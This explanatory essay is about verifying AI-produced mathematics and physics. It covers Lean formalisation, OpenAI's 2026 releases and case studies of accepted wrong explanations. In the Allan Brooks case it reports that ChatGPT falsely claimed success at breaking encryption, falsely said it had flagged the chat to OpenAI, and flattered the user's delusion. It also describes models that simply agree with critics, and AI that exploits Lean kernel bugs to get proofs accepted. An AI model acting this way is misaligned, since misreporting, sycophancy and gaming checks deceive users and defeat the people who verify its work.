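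Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a correct formal proof is no evidence that the written proof is correct. This is slightly too strong, because the formal proof shows that the theorem is true, which rules out one way the written proof could be wrong. Suppose a judge thinks a written proof has a 50% chance of being valid, and that an invalid one would still reach a true conclusion 60% of the time. Learning that the theorem is true raises the chance of validity to about 63%, which is far less support than readers would expect from the term "machine-checked".

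### What the impossibility result implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a faithful translation exists. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is trivial algebra but meaningful only if n exists.

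Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore set n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would accept the identity even though the original r doesn't exist.

For equations with enough unknowns, no computer program can decide in every case whether n exists, even if it could tell whether any other program eventually stops. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to show that faithful translation in general is harder than any given computational problem.

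This rules out an AI that correctly decides, for every possible text, whether to translate it, though not a faithful translation of any particular paper. An AI could also refuse to translate the textbook's remark until it had a proof that n exists, but it would then reject some texts that make sense. Human translators have no known way around the theorem either.

The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code. The lemmas involved have clear meanings, and someone could formalise them as written. The code differs because its authors needed only the final theorem.

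### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

Even a faithful formal statement may not answer the question people care about. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that many specialists considered the external force a loophole. They wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up through its own motion, without a force designed to make it do so.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution, and its official problem statement allows such a force. A mathematician can win by proving that flows without an external force always stay smooth or, under the statement's option C, by choosing a force and proving that a flow can break down under it. Both results could be true, because a contrived force could make a flow break down even if flows without one always stay smooth.

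Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that OpenAI had settled the official problem, but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". But Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach that uses an external force, pointed out that every known fluid is subject to one. Three mathematicians later posted a proof that OpenAI's method could not be extended to fluids without an external force, eleven days after an earlier AI-assisted result for frictionless fluids had started the final race.

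On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without an external force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that the numerical part had not been released at the time of writing, so other mathematicians could not rerun all of it.

Lean could not have settled the September dispute, because both sides agreed about what OpenAI had proved. Someone who read only that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" would have needed to know about option C to understand the disagreement.

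### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the release covers about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

Many of the problems were important. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About half the papers were unverified when they appeared. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of selected papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

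OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. That fits the idea that formalisation catches such mistakes, but the evidence is weak because a single error led to all three withdrawals. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have had none anyway.

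Three withdrawals are also weak evidence of how many errors remain. The AI reviewer found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, including problems that, according to Liu, OpenAI's own model had overlooked. As with AI-generated hypotheses, even a low error rate can produce many errors when there are many attempts. If OpenAI's screening passed a wrong proof for just 1% of the 4,000 problems, the release would contain about 40 wrong results.

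Errors can also spread from one paper to another. A 62-page paper in the release argues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new papers in the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains what to ask about the papers that did come with code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. His four questions amount to the following:

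1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, using only the accepted axioms?
4. Does an independent kernel also accept the proof?

*ProofVMM* (2026), a proposal for auditing Lean projects, treats these as the consensus tests for major machine-checked proofs. Buzzard had no reason to expect OpenAI's files to fail them, but as of November nobody had applied them systematically to the whole release.

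A small slip in writing a theorem's formal statement can change what the theorem says. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

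Buzzard says that about 45% of the 722 papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with code, which differs from the number of papers because one formalised theorem may serve several papers on the same problem. For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem. It released the code it had, and some formalisations seem to have been unfinished.

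How hard a statement is to check depends mostly on its definitions. One of the strongest results in the release is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts have reviewed. A Lean user could read the statement in minutes.

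The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom published a Lean proof of the theorem in October 2026. The file with the theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

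He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, that group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be unprovable. But a proof rules out only mistakes that make the statement false. If a definition were loose enough to cover extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and the proof could still succeed, so someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

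**Compiling the code.** Anyone can run Lean, but some proofs need unusual hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted his computer's memory. He would not comment on the proof until he could compile it, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in principle delete files.

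Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", or add a new axiom. An author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so gaps and added axioms are easy to detect if someone looks.

**Using another kernel.** The kernel is a program, so it can have soundness bugs, which could let it accept a proof of something false. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two reports on such bugs, dated 1 and 24 August 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in Lean, including in its kernel. This matters especially for AI-written proofs, because an AI that aims only to get its proof accepted by Lean could succeed by exploiting a bug.

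Lean's developers have since added a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision. It also proved that if a certain version of set theory is consistent, so is everything con-leche accepts. The official kernel checked that proof, so the kernels are not completely independent. Bugs could also come from the software that compiles and runs con-leche. The developers made a version in another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages' tools.

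Passing the last of the four tests does not guarantee passing the first. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website applied the tests to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved. Two of the files also failed to compile in the newest version of Lean, so a proof that passes today may need updating to pass in later versions.

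### The Connes dispute

OpenAI's August 2026 results led to a dispute over where the ideas came from. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents work by an internal version of OpenAI's Astra, and OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten results. One disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, roughly the claim that certain infinite groups can be recovered from the operator algebras built from them. Liu reports that researchers in the field suggested that key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work.

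The Lean proof establishes that the conjecture is false, no matter who first saw how to disprove it. Lean's kernel checks only whether each step is valid, so the proof can't be used to decide who deserves credit.

A judge may still care whether the model found the idea alone, because success without help is a reason to take its next unchecked argument more seriously. Success with an idea from human experts is weaker evidence about how the model will do on problems where nobody has already done the hard part.

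### Proof as a social process

It is also unclear who will read these Lean proofs. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read, discuss and simplify the proof and use the result in their own work, and mistakes tend to surface along the way. They were criticising attempts to prove computer programs correct, because they thought such proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read and so would never go through this process. They also observed that someone must first turn an informal requirement into a formal one, and that this step can't itself be formal.

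Supporters of formal proof can answer that the kernel now checks the long, dull part. It applies the same rules to line 12 million as to line one, which no referee would do. Formal proof can also become part of ordinary research. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor uses it this way, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Authors are well placed to do this because they know what their theorems should state.

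That answer is convincing for the proof itself, but De Millo and colleagues' point about turning informal ideas into formal ones still holds. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. It relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the results. One, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error. The kernel had accepted the code, and it took people who knew the subject to see that it formalised the wrong statements.

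Leading formalisers also want people to stay involved. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They write that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. One danger is a wrong definition in a shared library, because later proofs that used it would be formally valid but about something other than what their readers thought.

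The social process also needs experts who are willing to take part. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians did not ask for this work, and accuses OpenAI of disregarding norms that keep mathematics trustworthy. It says an advisory group on mathematics and AI had urged companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI says it consulted the same group and drew on its recommendations for the release. It has also promised to fund workshops and conferences for understanding major AI results.

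That work could take a lot of expert time. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. If each of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code needed nine readers, there would be about 3,600 reading assignments.

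## Case reports of wrong explanations that were accepted

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 stood for about a day, but other wrong explanations have lasted from a few days to eleven years. In each case below, someone tried to check the explanation and still accepted it.

### Allan Brooks and a new kind of mathematics

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after his young son showed him a video about it. Over the next three weeks he talked with the chatbot for 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a new mathematics. Hill and Freedman (2025) analysed the transcript for The New York Times in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

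According to the theory, which ChatGPT called "chronoarithmics", numbers "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. ChatGPT wrote that the theory could help with problems in logistics, astronomy and quantum physics, and that a simulation based on it had cracked the encryption that protects payments. It later added a levitation machine to the theory's claimed uses.

Brooks, who had not finished high school, had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the work was real. It reassured him each time. Every answer drew on the same conversation, so the later reassurances gave him little new information.

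Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack the encryption, but when these made little progress it reported success anyway, and Brooks could not tell that the reports were false. Terence Tao, who looked at the material for Hill and Freedman, said it mixed up the precise and looser meanings of mathematical terms. He thought the long, polished replies, often set out as numbered lists, made the work look rigorous. Length and confident wording had the same effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

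ChatGPT also had an explanation for evidence against the theory. Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies at its urging, and almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. The one person who replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof of what Brooks said he could do.

That request pointed to a test Brooks could have run without any mathematics. A friend could have encrypted a sentence with ordinary software and kept the key. If the theory worked, Brooks would have been able to read the sentence, and nothing ChatGPT wrote could have made up for a failure to do so.

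Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole transcript. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Nolan 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, Fortune's Chinese edition). Anyone who believed this would have thought people at the company could now examine the claims. Adler knew how such systems work, yet he began to doubt his own expertise as he read (Wilkins, *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*).

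### The second chatbot

Brooks stopped believing the theory when he described it and its supposed powers to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was all true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which wrote after a long exchange that the work was not real.

The change of model probably did not make the difference. Hill and Freedman tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 extracts of fewer than 20 messages from the original conversation and asking for the next reply. Wherever in the conversation they started, both models went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the work and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

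Hill and Freedman conclude that Gemini judged the story false because it received all the claims together in a first message, whereas ChatGPT had developed them over thousands of exchanges. Their test supports this, since it shows that changing the model was not enough to expose the story. They don't report the reverse test, giving ChatGPT the same summary in a fresh conversation, so a different model may still have helped. Even a new ChatGPT conversation may draw on earlier ones, because the feature that recalls past chats is on by default.

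Gemini's verdict was also about the conclusion and was based on a summary. Almost everyone who claims to have broken modern encryption with a new theory of numbers is wrong, so a reader can reasonably reject such a claim without examining the theory. A reader who did this would also reject the rare claim that was right. This reasoning helped Brooks because his conclusion was so unlikely, but it would be little help with a modest, plausible claim that had a mistake in the middle of its argument.

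Brooks's state of mind may have mattered too. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic or delusional. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is suing OpenAI.

### A physics paper built on an idea from GPT-5

Experts accepted the next explanation. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper in *Physics Letters B* in late 2025. Hsu says in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, having some copies of the models propose steps and others check them. He then checked the work himself, and the journal accepted it after peer review.

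The paper is about whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear without conflicting with relativity. In a nonlinear version, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that governs a particle depends on the particle's state. For example, a particle's average spin might change the forces acting on it.

Under relativity, the predictions of any such law must not depend on whose "now" a physicist uses, because observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. GPT-5 proposed testing whether a law meets this condition with the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, which describes what happens when a physicist advances time slightly at one place but not elsewhere. Advancing time at place A and then at a distant place B must give the same result as advancing it at B first and then at A.

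In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) works out this condition for nonlinear theories. The simplest such theory, in which the law at each place depends only on averages at that place, meets the condition if observations at distant places don't interfere with each other. But Hsu argues that nonlinear laws would destroy this independence over time, so even the simplest theory would fail.

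Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London responded within days of Hsu's announcement in a post called *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). At first he saw no reason to think the paper was wrong, but he called it unnecessary because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown about 35 years earlier that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows faster-than-light signals. On 7 December he added that the condition tests for the wrong property.

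Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, shows this by applying the condition to ordinary theories as well as nonlinear ones.

| What the law at each place involves | Ordinary version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| That place only | Passes | Passes |
| Distant places at the same moment | Fails | Fails |
| Other places at earlier times | Fails | Fails |

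The two columns are identical, so the condition detects whether a law is local and cannot detect whether it is nonlinear.

The conflict that Gisin and Polchinski found involves entangled particles. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins always turn out opposite, and the law for Bob's particle has an extra term proportional to its average spin. Before anyone measures, that average is 0 and the extra term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's average becomes −1 and the extra term appears at once, however far away he is. GPT-5's condition doesn't cover measurements like Alice's, so a theory with this problem can still satisfy it.

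In a comment under the post, Hsu defended the wider project, writing that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that these are worth examining with quantum field theory. He also pointed to a nonlinear model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, who believe Gisin and Polchinski's argument doesn't apply to it. Because the model fails the new condition, Hsu suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. But the ordinary version of the model, listed beside it in the table's last row, fails the condition too.

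Hsu was more tentative about a separate objection from the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, who wrote *AI's First Physics Paper*. Kajuri pointed to earlier work by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, which suggests that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation may not be well defined for quantum fields. Hsu answered that their result concerned large changes in time, not the tiny ones he had used. Kajuri asked Varadarajan, who said the result was specifically about tiny changes. Hsu then said he should read the work more carefully, but suggested that the problem might disappear in a theory with finitely many degrees of freedom, which Kajuri found plausible.

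The second half of Hsu's argument has also met a direct objection. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that nonlinear laws do not destroy the independence of distant observations, because once a physicist fixes the starting state, the averages in the law are numbers that change with time in a known way, and the law acts on observations like an ordinary one.

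Diósi's *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026) extends this into a general proof. In one example, a force on a particle depends on the particle's average position. That average swings like a pendulum, so anyone who knows how it starts can calculate the force at any later time.

In November 2026, Fedida and Kent wrote in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* that Oppenheim and Diósi had rebutted Hsu's analysis. These critics are not entirely independent, since Oppenheim thanks Kent for discussions, and Diósi, Fedida and Kent all work on nonlinear theories that Hsu's argument would rule out. Even so, their objections are specific, and Hsu does not answer them in either reply. Hsu's argument therefore looks wrong, although Hsu has not conceded this in either exchange.

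Physicists still disagree about whether nonlinear quantum theories violate relativity. Oppenheim holds that even local ones do. Diósi thinks the equation itself respects relativity, although measurements would still allow signals faster than light. Fedida and Kent propose a nonlinear theory that avoids such signals by letting a measurement affect other places only after light could have reached them. Hsu's conclusion could still be partly right, even though his paper's argument does not support it.

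### Why the error was hard to see

Hsu had warned that working with AI is like working with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss, The Decoder reports in *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. In this case, most of the calculations were sound. The mistake was partly in what they were supposed to measure, so a checker who asked only whether each line followed from the last could miss it. Oppenheim, an expert on the subject, missed it on his first reading.

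Hsu disclosed less about AI's role in the journal paper than in his other writing. In the paper's acknowledgements, he says he used AI mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. A commenter on Peter Woit's post *Theoretical Physics Slop* pointed out that the acknowledgements don't mention where the central idea came from.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also missed the error when Oppenheim gave them the paper, and found it only after he pointed them to it. GPT-5.1 then told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one". He describes a similar experience with a Nature paper that he and his colleagues had criticised. He told a model to expect at least two significant mistakes, and it could not find them, but it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed once he supplied the critique. A model that agrees with whatever it last read would do the same, so a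 model's agreement is also weak evidence that the critic is right.

### First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet released. They called the project First Proof and gave people a week to try AI systems on the questions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the group did not grade the results, so the verdicts came from informal discussion.

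OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model and posted its attempts on 14 February. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first believed its answer to question 2 was probably correct. By 20 February, the organisers' commentary and other readers' analysis had persuaded it that the answer was wrong. Based on experts' advice, it still thought five other answers were very likely correct.

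To check its answers, OpenAI's staff passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some questions they chose the best of several attempts. The post doesn't identify the error in the answer to question 2, or which of these steps that answer had been through. Choosing the attempt that looks best removes obvious failures, but it can also favour a convincing error over a clumsy one.

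The organisers had themselves tested AI systems on the same questions. Scientific American reports that the systems produced confident proofs for all ten questions and that only two were correct. Anyone who relied on the confident tone would have accepted eight wrong proofs.

In June 2026, about 30 specialists refereed 39 AI solutions to a second set of ten questions, without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the questions received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor repairs. Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Some based a key claim on "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the result. Tao had noticed the same pattern in AI-written proofs. A judge with limited time might therefore start with the steps that get the least explanation and look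 up the sources cited for them.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

People accepted persuasive wrong proofs long before AI. The four-colour theorem says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof of it in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890.

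Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe left such a region blank, assumed the rest of the map already had a valid colouring, and tried to free a colour for the blank region. This is difficult only if its neighbours use all four colours.

His method was to swap two colours in part of the map. For red and green, that part is a patch made up of a red region and every red or green region connected to it through other red or green regions. Swapping the two colours throughout the patch leaves a valid colouring, because no region bordering the patch is red or green.

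The proof is correct when the blank region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order. If the red neighbour's red–green patch does not include the green neighbour, swapping the two colours in that patch turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If the patch does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A blue–yellow swap starting at the blue neighbour then turns it yellow without changing the yellow neighbour, which frees blue.

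With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Suppose the order is red, blue, red, green, yellow. A single swap may free blue. If it can't, there must be a blue–green wall from the blue neighbour to the green one, and a blue–yellow wall from the blue neighbour to the yellow one. Kempe then made two swaps:

1. The blue–green wall separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so he swapped red and yellow, starting from that red neighbour, to turn it yellow.
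2. The blue–yellow wall separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so he swapped red and green, starting from that red neighbour, to turn it green.

No neighbour would then be red, and the blank region could be.

Either swap is safe alone. But the two walls can cross at a blue region, and the first swap may then turn a yellow part of the blue–yellow wall red. This opens a gap through which the second swap can reach the green neighbour and turn it red. Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which the method fails. The map can be coloured with four colours, so it refutes Kempe's argument but not the theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer.

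The flaw was easy to miss because the second half of the proof looks like the correct first half done twice. A checker who examined each swap separately, using the original colouring, would approve both. To find the error, the checker has to ask whether the second swap is still safe after the first.

### What exposed each error

| Case | Who accepted it | What exposed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
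| Brooks | Brooks and some of his friends | A chatbot that had not seen the conversation | About three weeks |
| Hsu | Hsu, his AI checkers and the journal | A specialist who tried the condition on ordinary theories | Weeks from the preprint |
| First Proof, question 2 | OpenAI | The organisers and other readers | Less than a week |
| Kempe | Mathematicians generally | A map on which the method fails | Eleven years |

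No one found the error in these cases by asking the explanation's author to look again. ChatGPT acknowledged the error to Brooks only after Gemini had given its verdict, and GPT-5.1 recognised the flaw in Hsu's paper only after Oppenheim had pointed it out.

A second reader was not enough either. Several models and a journal's referees reviewed Hsu's work, and the models that joined Brooks's conversation partway through endorsed his theory. The successful critics had something that the explanation did not supply. Heawood had a particular map, Oppenheim had the ordinary theories to compare, and the First Proof organisers had their own solutions. Gemini was given only a summary of Brooks's theory, but this let it consider the claim without the three weeks of encouragement in the original conversation.

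Oppenheim's and Heawood's methods are the most useful for judging a new explanation because they don't require knowing the correct answer in advance. Oppenheim and Heawood each applied the argument to a case its author had not considered and examined the result. A judge could follow either test once someone had suggested it, but it took a specialist to think of it.

### Errors that nobody has found

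We cannot estimate from these cases how often people accept wrong explanations. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week when Brooks's story appeared, and nobody knows how many had accepted an explanation from it, or how many of those explanations were right. The second First Proof trial is different because its referees graded every solution, including the good ones.

The record also leaves out errors that nobody has found, which can make subtle errors look rare. Suppose people accept 100 wildly implausible explanations and 900 with a subtle flaw. If outsiders expose 90% of the first kind and 1% of the second, the record will contain 90 implausible explanations and nine subtly flawed ones, even though people accepted nine times as many of the subtly flawed ones.

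The short delays in the AI cases are misleading for a similar reason. All three cases date from 2025 or 2026, so they could only include errors that people found quickly. If a flaw in an AI proof accepted in 2025 went unnoticed for as long as Kempe's did, nobody would find it until 2036.
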